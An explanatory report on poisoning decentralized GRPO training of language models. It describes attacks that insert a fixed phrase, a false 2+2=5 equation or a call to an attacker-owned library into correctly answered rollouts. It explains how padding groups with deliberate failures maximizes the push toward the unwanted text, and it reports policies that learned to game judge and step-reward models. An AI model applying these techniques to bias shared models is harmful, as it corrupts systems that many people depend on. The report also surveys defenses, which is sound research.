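# Biasing a Shared Policy Through Cherry-Picked or Crafted Trajectory Submissions

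## How open networks train one policy from many contributors' rollouts

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a question, a scoring rule grades the answer, and the training software adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Generating the answers takes most of the computing power, but the answers are only text, which is easy to send over an ordinary internet connection. Since 2025, a few projects have therefore had outside contributors generate the answers on their own machines, some as volunteers and others earning cryptocurrency tokens. These contributors gain some influence over the finished model because it learns from the text they choose to submit, even if they cannot change its weights or the scoring rule.

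A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), given the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities over a whole response gives the probability of that response, so the model defines a distribution over responses to a prompt. In reinforcement learning, this distribution is called the policy. A rollout is one response that the policy generates, along with any tool calls it makes on the way. A verifiable reward is a score that a fixed rule computes from the rollout, typically 1 if the final answer matches the stored one or the program passes its unit tests, and 0 otherwise. Anyone who has the rule and the answer key can compute the same score without reading the reasoning.

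### From a score to a changed probability

Training looks for weights that make the expected reward as high as possible. Write π(y | x) for the probability that the policy gives response y to prompt x, and r(y) for the reward. The expected reward is the sum of π(y | x) · r(y) over all possible responses. Its gradient, the direction in which to move the weights, is

gradient = average, over rollouts y drawn from π, of r(y) · ∇ log π(y | x)

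The step from a sum to an average uses the identity ∇π = π · ∇ log π. It is what makes the method practical, since nobody can list every possible response but anybody can draw a few and average them. The logarithm also splits a response into its tokens:

log π(y | x) = log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + log π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) + …

so one reward for the whole response becomes a push on each token in it.

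In practice, trainers replace the raw reward with an advantage, a number that is positive for rollouts better than some baseline and negative for worse ones. For example, say the policy gives three candidate tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 at one position, and the rollout contains the third. The policy computes these probabilities from scores called logits. A gradient step that raises the chosen token's log-probability raises its logit in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability, so here 0.8. It lowers the other two logits in proportion to their own probabilities, 0.5 and 0.3. With an advantage of 1.73 and a step size of 0.1 applied directly to the logits, the third token's probability rises from 0.20 to about 0.24. With an advantage of −0.58, it drops to about 0.19. A real update changes weights that all positions share, so it also affects probabilities in other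 contexts. Because of the factor 1 − p, a given advantage changes a token's logit most when the policy was very unlikely to choose that token.

Most open networks compute the advantage with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The policy answers each prompt several times, and these rollouts form a group. The advantage of rollout i is

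Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation

where the mean and standard deviation run over the rewards in the group. Take four rollouts with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √0.1875, about 0.433. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. (Software that divides by three instead of four when it computes the variance gets 1.5 and −0.5.) The four advantages add up to zero. If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the group teaches the policy nothing.

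GRPO applies this single number to every token of a rollout. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) identifies this as the root of the method's weakness to attack. In the example, every token of the correct rollout gets 1.73, whether it is part of the calculation or a side remark.

A second gap is that the gradient formula is valid only for rollouts sampled from the policy itself, but trainers can compute it on text from any source. They can correct for a mismatch with importance ratios, which divide the current policy's probability for a token by its probability under the distribution that produced it, but the accuracy of the correction depends on how well they know that distribution.

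### One training step of INTELLECT-2

Prime Intellect, a company that builds open tools for training models, ran the first large test of reinforcement learning on strangers' hardware. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) describe the test in *INTELLECT-2*. They started with QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, and trained it further on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. Participation was permissionless, meaning that anyone with suitable hardware could join as a worker, but the trainer and validators were machines the project trusted.

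A step begins when the training cluster publishes the current policy's weights, a 62-gigabyte file, through a tier of relay servers. Delivery to all workers took 14 minutes on average. Each worker checks the file against a published checksum before using it, because rollouts from damaged weights would fail inspection later.

Each worker then checks a central counter to see which step still lacks rollouts, gets prompts from a seeded draw that it cannot choose, writes the responses, and runs any programs they contain. One step needs 4,096 rollouts, 16 for each of 256 prompts. The worker uploads the text with its reported rewards and advantages and a TOPLOC proof, which is a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activations for every 32 tokens.

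Next, a validator runs the finished text through its own copy of the policy in one pass, which is up to 100 times faster than generating it token by token, and compares the activations with the fingerprint. This exposes workers that ran a smaller or altered model, but it cannot alone establish that the policy generated the text, because the right model produces genuine activations for any text. Validators therefore also check the probability the policy assigns to the submitted tokens and confirm that each response either reached the maximum length or stopped at a plausible point. They examine random subsets of the files, usually within a minute. A worker whose file is rejected receives a penalty and loses its place in the pool.

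The trusted machines perform the update. The trainer first waits for a full batch of rollouts with non-zero advantages, and may request more from the workers to fill it. It then computes token log-probabilities with its own copy of the policy, because those from the workers' inference software were numerically unstable. Finally, it takes eight optimizer steps, each on 512 rollouts.

The task reward was either 1 or 0. Jaghouar and colleagues gave no partial credit for passing some of a problem's unit tests, because that would have encouraged the policy to memorize the public tests. They subtracted a length penalty of 0.0003 for each token by which a response missed the target length given in its prompt, so a response 1,000 tokens too long lost 0.3. The length penalty is also a fixed rule that anyone can apply to the text.

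In INTELLECT-2, broadcasting weights, generating rollouts and training all overlap, so the rollouts in a batch come from weights at least two steps old. In a preliminary test on a model of 1.5 billion parameters, training with delays of up to four steps matched the reward curve of ordinary synchronous training. The workers did about 4.5 times as much computing as the trainer. INTELLECT-2 is better evidence that the training system works than that it produces a stronger model. The finished model was only slightly better than the starting model, with its score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rising from 76.6 to 78.8 and its score on a test of instruction-following falling from 83.4 to 81.5.

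### Sharing without a central trainer

Gensyn, a company developing a network for decentralized machine learning, dropped the central trainer. In its method, Swarm Sampling Policy Optimization (SAPO), every participant trains its own model. In each round, a participant answers a batch of questions and broadcasts some of the answers as plain text, together with the questions and their correct solutions (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025, *Sharing is Caring*). It then builds a training set from some of its own rollouts and some of the others', scores them all with its own reward function, and updates its policy.

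Nodes share rollouts as text, so they can run different models. A receiving node converts the text into its own tokens and computes their probabilities as if its own policy had written them, "regardless of how unlikely" that is, in the paper's words. Amico and colleagues note that humans could in principle act as generators in the swarm, without running a model.

Their controlled experiment trained eight copies of a small Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters for 2,000 rounds on puzzles in logic, arithmetic and similar subjects. Nodes that trained only on their own rollouts collected a total reward of 562. The total was 854 when each round used six local groups of rollouts and two from the swarm, 1,093 with four of each (94% more than in isolation), and 946 with two local groups and six from the swarm. Some of that gain may not come from sharing, because the sharing nodes could discard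 rollouts with zero advantage before drawing from the pool, while the isolated nodes had to train on everything they produced.

Two of the paper's observations bear on what a hostile contributor could do. Performance swung up and down when models relied heavily on outside rollouts, which Amico and colleagues attribute partly to good models learning from the answers of worse ones. They also found that they could drop a separate reward for correct formatting, because the right format spread through the swarm almost at once without it. The format still earned reward indirectly, since the scoring program needed it to find the answer, but it passed from one model to another through shared text alone.

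### Open networks in late 2026

Few large public networks of either design are known to be running. Gensyn offered SAPO through RL Swarm, a permissionless network that thousands of people joined with their own machines. By November 2026, the company had retitled its guide to the network *RL Swarm (Paused)*. The guide states that no official swarms are running and refers visitors to community-owned ones.

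Prime Intellect went back to a data center for its next model. The company's *INTELLECT-3* reports that supervised training and reinforcement learning for the 106-billion-parameter model together took two months on a single cluster of 512 Nvidia H200 processors. Sacra's *Prime Intellect* dates the model to November 2025 and the general release of the company's managed training service to May 2026.

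A third project, grail, pairs a central trainer with miners who earn tokens on Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that hosts AI projects as separate "subnets". Covenant, the lab behind grail, announced in April 2026 that it was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Covenant accused Bittensor's co-founder of keeping control over the network. *State of Bittensor* (Gaspar, 2026) reports that Covenant also sold all its subnet tokens.

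Newer projects are smaller or take a different form. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes a run in which 14 Apple computers in four countries generated rollouts for an 8.3-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, while a single data-center processor did the training. The model's first-try accuracy on held-out biomedical questions rose from 29% to 63%. One of the computers was Miahi's own laptop, and the run is more informative about slow connections and mismatched hardware than about hostile strangers. The project page *Bittensor Subnet 47* describes a scheme on Bittensor in which miners improve a 4-billion-parameter model themselves. They commit to the model and to 10,000 rows of its output before they learn which 320 rows the validators will audit.

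The largest permissionless run among these projects, described in *Covenant-72B* (2026), used open contributors to pre-train a 72-billion-parameter model, not for reinforcement learning. In pre-training, a model learns to predict existing text, so there are no rollouts to submit. Open training also has far less computing power than the leading laboratories. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale*, written when xAI's Grok 4 was a frontier model, put the gap at about 1,000 times for the largest internet-trained models of that time.

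### Who supplies a group

GRPO scores each rollout against the others in its group, so it matters who generated the others. Blagoev and colleagues distinguish two ways for m workers to equally share a batch of B prompts with G rollouts each. In vertical sharing, each worker locally selects B/m prompts and generates all G rollouts for each of them. In horizontal sharing, all workers answer the same B prompts, and each contributes G/m rollouts to every group.

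The experiments used four participants and 32 prompts, with a group of 12 rollouts per prompt. In vertical sharing, each participant writes all 12 rollouts for 8 of the prompts. In horizontal sharing, each participant writes 3 of the 12 rollouts for every prompt. Each participant writes 96 rollouts either way, a quarter of the total. But vertical sharing lets one participant determine every reward used to compute a group's mean and standard deviation, while in horizontal sharing three quarters of those rewards come from other participants' rollouts.

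SAPO uses vertical sharing, since each node generates all the answers to its own questions. INTELLECT-2 seems to have been vertical too, because its workers reported advantages, which a worker cannot compute without the rewards of the whole group. But its workers could not choose their prompts freely, as vertical sharing usually allows, because the seeded draw selected them.

### What a worker controls

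A worker may be able to choose the prompts it answers. In SAPO, each worker picks them from its own dataset. A network that assigns prompts prevents this to the extent that it can check that workers used the prompts they were given.

The worker also controls the tokens it submits. They may be an unedited sample from the policy, but the worker could instead have edited a sample, taken the text from another model or typed it by hand.

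A worker can generate far more rollouts than it needs and submit only those that suit it. This selection is harder to detect from outside because each submitted rollout may be a genuine sample.

Finally, a worker may control the numbers that accompany the text, chiefly the reward and the log-probability of each token. The checks in Templar Research's *grail-v0*, which describes grail's design, suggest what a paid worker might falsify. Validators in grail compare the tokens, prompt, reward, log-probabilities and internal activations with what they expect or can compute themselves.

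The attacks described below assume that other parties recompute every reward, so the attacker has to work with true scores and can't use the crudest attack, which would be to report false ones. This assumption holds in grail, where validators recompute rewards, and in the setting of Blagoev and colleagues, where every participant scores incoming rollouts locally.

It fits the other two systems less well. For INTELLECT-2, Jaghouar and colleagues list checks that require a reported reward to fall within set bounds, but they don't mention recomputing it. In SAPO, the receiver does compute the reward, but the sender supplies the correct solution along with the question, so a receiver that trusts this solution lets the sender decide which answers count as correct. If either weakness is real, the attacker's task is easier than the one studied here.

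The attacker's other assumed capabilities come from Blagoev and colleagues. They assume that several dishonest participants cooperate, know the reward function, and hold the final answers or unit tests, as every participant must in a network where each scores the others' work. The attackers also have a full worked solution to each problem they attack. Common training sets include such solutions, and an attacker without one can query the policy until a response scores 1. In a network like INTELLECT-2, which sends the weights to every worker, the attacker can also calculate the probability the policy assigns to any text before submitting it.

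The attackers' influence depends on their share of the rollouts, which is 25% in most of the experiments by Blagoev and colleagues. Two dishonest nodes among eight supply the same share as one among four. The attackers cannot alter the weights, the reward function or anyone else's submissions. A wrong answer from an attacker scores 0 like any other, and if others in the group succeed, the update pushes the policy away from it. An attacker therefore has to get the answer right for the policy to learn to imitate the rollout.

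## Unwanted content inside correct answers

A response with a correct final answer can also contain unwanted text. In the mathematics task that Blagoev and colleagues attacked, the scoring program checks only for the right number between two answer tags. An attacker can insert a sentence or falsify an equation in the reasoning before the tags and still receive the full reward.

### One advantage for every token

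GRPO multiplies the gradient of every token in a rollout by the same advantage. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this multiplier the token's credit. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that the credit is uniform when the reward depends only on the outcome, so a correct answer reinforces even the "irrelevant preamble and filler" in its rollout.

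Honest rollouts contain filler too, but most of it appears in both correct and wrong answers. The advantages in a group add up to zero, so if a stock opening occurs in the same share of correct and wrong rollouts, its positive and negative pushes cancel. An attacker prevents this by putting the unwanted text only in correct answers. For example, in a group of 12, the attacker might supply three correct rollouts, and honest workers three correct and six wrong ones. Half the rollouts are correct, so each correct one has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one has −1. A phrase that appears only in the attacker's three rollouts gets three pushes of +1 and none of −1.

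The policy eventually starts to write the phrase itself, in both right and wrong answers. Training reinforces the phrase in right answers and discourages it in wrong ones, and these effects roughly cancel. The attacker's rollouts continue to reinforce it. Because the phrase doesn't lower the reward, no reward penalty discourages the policy from using it.

The update also does not depend on where the text came from. Blagoev and colleagues make one update per batch and treat every rollout as the current policy's own, so the importance ratio is the policy's probability divided by itself, which is 1 even for a sentence the policy would almost never produce.

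Training reinforces some unwanted text even without an attacker. Lou, Xu and colleagues (2026) call this positive-credit contamination in *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens*. They had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in positive-advantage rollouts from the first 50 GRPO updates of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The marked errors covered between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens at the checkpoints they examined. One rewarded rollout from a larger model lapsed into broken formulas and stray Korean before recovering and reaching the right answer.

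Wrong mathematics can survive in the same way. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) sorts 131 flaws in a model's correctly answered problems into six kinds. In 15 cases, the error had no effect on the result. For example, a solution may find x = −5 instead of 5 when the question asks only for the absolute value of x. An attacker who falsifies an equation produces this kind of error on purpose and repeats the same one every time.

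### Three attacks on small models

Blagoev and colleagues published their study in the *Findings of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in July 2026. They trained four copies of a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, three honest and one malicious, with one update per iteration. The mathematics prompts came from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. For programming, a coding version of the same model answered mathematics questions by writing short Python programs, which scored 1 if they printed the right answer. The researchers ran each experiment for 100 iterations with five random seeds and measured the share of the honest models' rollouts that showed the intended behavior.

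In the simplest attack, the malicious worker took solutions from the dataset and put a fixed phrase, the title of a Radiohead album, at the start of the reasoning. The workers shared groups horizontally, so honest rollouts competed with the poisoned ones on every prompt. During the first 15 iterations or so, the honest models often wrote versions of the phrase that were a word or two off. Within about 40 iterations, nearly 100% of their rollouts contained the exact phrase. In a harder variant, the attacker put a string of nonsense words at the start of every sentence, and the honest models learned that too.

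The false equation was 2 + 2 = 5 or 2 × 2 = 5. Blagoev and colleagues wrote solutions by hand for questions where 2 + 2 or 2 × 2 comes up naturally. They changed only that equation and left the other calculations alone, so the final answer stayed correct. This attack needs vertical sharing because the attacker has to choose the questions. Its success rate leveled off at about 90%, partly because the models sometimes wrote a different wrong result, such as 2 × 2 = 6, which did not count as a success.

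The honest models did not copy the attacker's trick of keeping the final answer correct. In one of their rollouts, two people took 2 + 2 = 5 rides at six tickets each, and the extra ride made the total wrong. The honest models' accuracy dropped sharply on held-out questions that require adding or multiplying 2 and 2. Wrong answers receive a reward of 0, but this probably corrected the error too rarely to offset the attacker's submissions, since such questions are a small part of the dataset and the attacker could submit groups for them at every iteration.

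In the programming attack, the malicious worker replaced some of the arithmetic in working programs with calls to an outside library, which the attacker could own. The library could behave normally throughout training and turn malicious after the model is deployed. More than half of the honest models' programs ended up using it, the lowest success rate of the three attacks. Blagoev and colleagues counted a program as a failure if it imported the library but never called its functions, or if it called functions that the library did not have. These rules probably understate the danger, because importing a Python library runs the code in it. The attack was also the easiest to notice, because the honest models' training reward fell significantly, whereas it fell only slightly during the phrase attack.

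The models are small and the tasks are easy, and the speed of the attacks depends partly on the settings. The learning rate was 2 × 10⁻⁵, twenty times Lou and colleagues' rate, and at a lower rate an attacker would probably need many more iterations. Blagoev and colleagues also repeated the attacks on models with 3 billion parameters. Attack success passed 50% after 20 iterations, although most attacks took more iterations to work than on the smaller models. The code attack did no better than before.

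Better models slow the attacker because a correct answer gets a smaller advantage when most of the group is correct. If the attacker's three rollouts are the only correct ones among 12, each gets an advantage of 1.73. If eight of the nine honest rollouts are also correct, that advantage drops to 0.30. Blagoev and colleagues did not test models large enough to solve nearly every problem at the start. Against such models, the attacker would have to look for harder prompts.

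A network could keep the answer key from its workers as a defense. The attacker can get around this by sampling several solutions to the prompt, taking the most common final answer as correct, and writing the unwanted content into a solution with that answer. With the inserted phrase, this worked about as well as having the key. It should work less well on problems the model usually gets wrong, because a poisoned rollout with a wrong answer trains the model away from the phrase.

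### Checking that each token is plausible

If every worker runs the same model, a receiver can test whether that model could have written a submitted rollout. It feeds the text through its own copy once and checks how each token ranks among the possible next tokens at that position. The workers in these experiments sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens, so an honest rollout never contains a token outside the top 50, and the receiver can reject any rollout that does.

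The check stopped the inserted phrase and the unwanted library. Each contains at least one token outside the policy's top 50, because the phrase has nothing to do with the problem and the policy has no reason to import the package. In a blog post about the study, Blagoev and colleagues report that the check caught every inserted phrase but only about 20% of the false equations.

After "2 + 2 =", the natural continuation is a number, and there are only ten digits. The digit 5 can therefore rank among the top 50 tokens even if the policy gives it a very small probability. A test that checks only rank treats it like any other token in the top 50. Each accepted rollout then makes the 5 more probable, so later submissions pass more easily.

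The method also depends on workers cutting off their sampling at a known rank. If they sample from the whole vocabulary, honest rollouts will occasionally contain very unlikely tokens, and the receiver has to decide how many to allow. The method fails where participants train different models, as they can in Gensyn's SAPO, because the receiver would need a copy of every sender's model. A worker that holds the shared weights can also run the check on its own rollout before submitting it, and Blagoev and colleagues did not test attackers who adapted in this way. They suggest making generation exactly reproducible from a public seed, which would expose any edited token, but they did not build such a system.

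### Asking another model to judge the answer

Their other defense does not need identical models. A separate language model reads the question and the submitted solution, writes a criticism, and accepts or rejects the solution. The reward becomes

reward = (1 if the final answer is correct, else 0) × (1 if the judge accepts, else 0)

A rejected rollout stays in its group with a score of 0, so if others in the group succeed, the update makes the unwanted text less likely.

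Blagoev and colleagues chose a yes-or-no decision because early in training the honest models write mostly gibberish, so on a graded scale a polished solution with one odd sentence would score far above the rest. They tested Qwen2.5 judges of three sizes on honest solutions from GSM8K and on 100 poisoned solutions of each kind, running each poisoned solution four times.

| Judge | Accepts false equation | Accepts inserted phrase | Accepts honest solution |
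|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, with criticism | 7.4% | 38% | 83.2% |
| 14B, with criticism | 1.54% | 3.75% | 74.75% |
| 14B, decision only | 19.44% | 86% | 95% |
| 32B, with criticism | 1.23% | 37% | 96% |

Writing a criticism first made a large difference to the 14B judge, especially for the inserted phrase. The largest judge was the best at mathematics but missed the phrase ten times as often as the 14B judge, often without mentioning it in its criticism. Blagoev and colleagues suspect that larger models focus on the task and ignore irrelevant additions. These judges all date from 2024, and a network could now use much stronger ones, but this result is a reason to test a judge on the content it has to catch.

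The 14B judge also rejected about a quarter of the honest solutions, accepting 74.75%. The formula treats a rejected correct solution like a wrong one. If eight of 12 honest rollouts are correct and the judge rejects two of those eight, the group has six successes, and each wrongly rejected solution gets an advantage of −1. The acceptance rate may be lower for real rollouts, because the 74.75% figure comes from the dataset's reference solutions, which are cleaner than the text a small model writes in training.

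*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, gives an index, J, for estimating the effect of such mistakes. J is 1 minus the false acceptance rate minus the false rejection rate. If the errors are random, the average difference in reward between a good and a bad answer shrinks from 1 to J, and the learning signal shrinks with it. For the inserted phrase, the 14B judge has a J of 0.71 with criticism and 0.09 without. The 32B judge reaches only 0.59, despite accepting nearly all honest solutions.

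In theory, a positive J is enough for a policy to keep learning in the right direction, and *Rate or Fate?* (2026) supports this with GRPO experiments on programming tasks. In a shared group, though, poisoned rollouts still gain on average if the judge accepts them more often than the other rollouts earn reward. If the judge accepted 37% of poisoned rollouts, the phrase would keep its advantage until honest rollouts earned reward more than 37% of the time. At 3.75%, it would lose that advantage almost at once.

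In training, the 14B judge completely stopped the phrase attack, but the false equation spread until about iteration 50, after which the honest models unlearned it. Vertical sharing may explain the delay, because the attacker supplies the whole group, so no honest rollouts compete with the poisoned ones. If all 12 rollouts in a group are poisoned and the judge's decisions are independent, at least one passes the judge in about 17% of groups. A rollout that is the only success among the 12 has an advantage of 3.3.

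The evidence on code is inconsistent. The published paper reports that the judge also stopped the library attack, but Blagoev and colleagues write in their blog post that they did not use the judge successfully on programming tasks because code is hard to assess.

They also left out attackers who write text to sway the judge. Gupta and Joshi found that this weakness is common. They conclude that random errors mostly slow learning, while false acceptances that a policy can learn to trigger may cause training to stall or collapse. In one study they cite, the judge accepted a generic opening, and 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Stronger judges are vulnerable too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes policies that learned to get high scores from judges trained to reason by writing adversarial outputs. Multiplying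 the judge's decision by the answer check blocks the crudest of these tricks, since an empty response gets no reward, but an attacker could still combine a correct answer with persuasive text.

Checking the reasoning can help honest training as well. Mang and colleagues trained a reward model that scores an entire solution against a list of criteria written for that problem. Policies trained with it outperformed those trained on final answers alone across four mathematics benchmarks, and made 71% fewer unexplained jumps to the correct result. Such criteria should catch a false equation, but a stray phrase is not a mathematical mistake and may need its own criterion.

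### Self-judging and staying close to the starting model

A separate judge requires computing power, so Blagoev and colleagues also tried using the 1.5-billion-parameter models to judge the rollouts they received, but the false equation still spread. In the first iterations, the models had trouble solving problems and seldom produced a usable yes or no. In every experiment, they eventually output yes for every rollout.

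The cause was that training rewarded a model for solving problems but gave it no feedback on whether it had been right to accept a rollout. Accepting a poisoned rollout gave the model a correct answer with full reward, while rejecting it gave the model nothing. To learn to judge submissions, the model would need to know which ones were malicious, but if the network had that information, it would not need a model to judge them.

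They also tested a KL penalty, a common addition to reinforcement learning that discourages the policy from moving away from its starting model. It subtracts β times the KL divergence, which measures how much the two models' distributions differ. The starting model would almost never write the attacker's phrase, so the penalty ought to discourage it. But with β at 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty gave little protection against the phrase and made honest learning worse.

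The penalty applies to every change, wanted or not. An untrained model has to change a lot to learn the answer format and solve problems, while a short phrase alters only a few tokens of a response. A β that allows the large change will probably also allow the small one. Blagoev and colleagues tested only these two values of β and only the phrase, but a false equation changes even less text.

They decided against discarding rollouts with unusually high rewards, a method borrowed from defenses for other kinds of shared training. Early in training, this would remove the rare correct answers that the policy needs to learn from.

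### Credit for single steps or tokens

All these defenses accept or reject whole rollouts. In principle, a reward for each step or token could reinforce the useful parts of a poisoned rollout without reinforcing the rest. Blagoev and colleagues name this as future work but call it impractical for now, because it requires a model that can already judge the task token by token.

Adding such a reward to GRPO would not stop training from reinforcing an irrelevant phrase. Singh and colleagues write a token's combined credit as Aᵢ + w, where Aᵢ is the shared advantage and w is higher for steps that make success more likely and lower for steps that make it less likely. An irrelevant phrase does neither, so its w is zero and it still receives the full Aᵢ. Training would stop reinforcing the phrase only if the step reward replaced the shared advantage.

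Singh and colleagues tested a method that can be used in either way. It cuts each rollout into six segments and generates several continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer estimates the chance of success at that point, and each segment's credit is the change in this estimate. Used alone, this credit should be near zero for a neutral phrase or library import, and negative for a false equation if the continuations carry the error forward. But a segment covers many tokens, so a phrase in the same segment as a useful calculation would get the same credit.

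The method also generates many extra tokens. With four continuations from each cut, the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens. On a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, ordinary GRPO made 584 updates with the same number of tokens that the combined version used for 50, and the combined version's final accuracy was 14.3 percentage points lower. With equal training time, it was 7.8 points lower. None of four variants, including one that used the changes in estimated success as the advantages, did better than ordinary GRPO. The extra tokens would be even harder to justify in an open network, because the trainer could not trust an attacker's continuations, and generating its own would take about ten times as many tokens as the rollouts it was checking.

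A process reward model is cheaper. It is a trained model that reads a solution and scores each step directly. These models can make an attacker's additions more profitable, as Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026), in *EST-PRM*, found by inserting redundant steps that left the answer unchanged. If a solution's score is the average over its k steps, inserting m more changes it by

m / (k + m) × (average score of the inserted steps − average score of the original steps)

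so harmless padding raises the total whenever the model likes it better than the real work. With the process reward model Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, padding raised the score by more than 10% in 47.6% of cases.

False statements also get through. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) inserted unfounded assumptions into solutions, a change similar to the equation attack. The average score fell by 0.78 with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM but only by 0.15 with a Skywork model, and even the Qwen model missed many cases. Adding or removing redundant wording changed the average scores by at most 0.04.

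They then trained policies with GRPO on these scores alone. The scores rose above 0.8 with the Skywork model and to 1.0 with the Qwen model, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) reports similar failures, in which policies learned to write empty, nonsensical or single-step responses. A network that kept the final-answer check would not reward most of these, but it would still reward a correct answer padded with any text the step scorer rated highly.

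Lou and colleagues offer a cheaper way of adjusting credit token by token, called TACO. It leaves negative advantages alone and reduces positive credit for tokens that the policy itself finds surprising. If p is the policy's probability for a token and H is the entropy of its next-token distribution, a measure of uncertainty that is close to 0 when the policy is nearly sure, TACO reduces the credit when

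p < 0.01 · e^(−H)

The credit shrinks as p falls further below this threshold, but never to less than one tenth of its original value. This adds negligible computation because it uses only probabilities the trainer can compute during the update. Across four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, TACO raised average scores by 2.2 to 3.2 points over ordinary GRPO.

Lou and colleagues tested TACO only on honest rollouts, but its formula can be used to estimate how it would treat an attacker's. At first, the improbable tokens of an inserted phrase would get about a tenth of their usual credit. This would slow the attack but not stop it, and the tokens would get full credit once the phrase became probable enough. TACO could treat the false equation more strictly than the top-50 check does. If the policy completes "2 + 2 =" with 4 at a probability near 1 and with 5 at a probability of 0.001,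 the 5 can still rank in the top 50, but TACO would cut its credit to about a fifth. At a probability of 0.02, the 5 would keep all its credit.

Removing the remaining credit would hurt training on honest submissions. When Lou and colleagues set that credit to zero for every token below the threshold, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's average score fell from 31.7 to 29.1, because some improbable tokens in correct answers are useful discoveries.

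## Skewing advantages by controlling the make-up of a group

In GRPO, the advantage of a correct rollout depends on how many other rollouts in its group succeed. An attacker can therefore increase a poisoned rollout's advantage by changing only the other rollouts in the group.

### How hard a poisoned group pushes

Suppose poisoned rollouts make up a share p of a group and earn a reward of 1, while all the others earn 0. The mean reward is p and the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so each poisoned rollout has the advantage

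(1 − p) / √(p(1 − p)) = √((1 − p) / p)

GRPO gives rare successes the largest advantages. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) presents it as useful that GRPO strongly reinforces a policy's few successes on a problem it seldom solves and only lightly penalizes its failures. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, calculate that a lone correct rollout in a group of 16 has an advantage of 3.87, compared with 1 when half the group is correct. They add that clipping, a standard safeguard in GRPO, does not limit this advantage because it bounds only the importance ratio.

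The unwanted text appears in every poisoned rollout, so its total effect also depends on how many there are. Multiplying the advantage by the share p gives the push on that text, averaged over the group:

push = p · √((1 − p) / p) = √(p(1 − p))

Each extra poisoned rollout lowers the advantage of the others but adds its own contribution. The push is largest when exactly half the group is poisoned. For a group of 12, the formulas give:

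| Poisoned successes (the rest fail) | Advantage of each | Push | Share of the maximum push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.32 | 0.28 | 55% |
| 3 | 1.73 | 0.43 | 87% |
| 6 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 87% |
| 12 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Dividing by 11 instead of 12 when computing the variance shrinks all these advantages by about 4% but doesn't move the peak.

Blagoev and colleagues plotted the same curve for groups of 12 to 32 rollouts. They concluded that an attack works best when about half the group is poisoned and should still succeed when one fifth is, since the formula there gives 80% of its maximum.

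Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove a more general result. With rewards of 0 and 1, a group's update equals the average gradient of the correct rollouts minus that of the wrong ones, multiplied by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is exact for any group size, as long as the trainer treats the rollouts as fresh samples from the current policy. They did not have attackers in mind, but their proof does not depend on where the text came from. In a poisoned group, the policy moves toward the average poisoned rollout and away from the average failing one.

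### Answers written to fail

In vertical sharing, the attacker writes every rollout in the group. If all 12 are correct and poisoned, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Deliberately replacing six with wrong answers maximizes the training signal toward the unwanted text, even though only half as many rollouts contain it.

The failing answers lower the group's mean reward, so each poisoned success exceeds the mean by more. Blagoev and colleagues therefore advise a vertical attacker to submit half the group as poisoned answers and half as random gibberish. They derive this advice from the curve. The experiment they cite in support varied the share of malicious rollouts in horizontal groups, so it tests the curve's general shape but not the use of gibberish as filler.

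The update also pushes the policy away from the filler. This should matter little if the filler is gibberish, which the policy would rarely generate anyway.

A network cannot rely on filtering out gibberish, which is easy to spot, because any wrong answer earns 0 and can serve as filler. The number of failures may be a better clue. If the policy normally solves a prompt 90% of the time, an honest group of 12 will contain six or fewer correct answers only about once in 1,800 groups. A validator that sampled a few answers of its own could notice the mismatch on easy prompts. But on prompts the policy solves about half the time, an engineered group would have an ordinary success rate.

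A judge model can supply the failures by accident, because each poisoned rollout it rejects serves as filler for the ones it accepts.

### Honest successes dilute the push

In horizontal sharing, other workers supply most of the group. If the attacker's share is p and honest rollouts succeed at rate q, the group's mean reward is

m = p + (1 − p)q

and the push on the unwanted text becomes

push = p · √((1 − m) / m)

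At p = 0.25, the push is 0.43 if honest rollouts always fail, 0.16 if they succeed 60% of the time, and 0.07 if they succeed 90% of the time. The last figure slightly overstates the push because it uses the average success rate. In a group of 12, all nine honest rollouts will succeed 39% of the time, and if the attacker's three also succeed, the group has no effect. Averaging over all outcomes lowers the push from 0.07 to 0.056.

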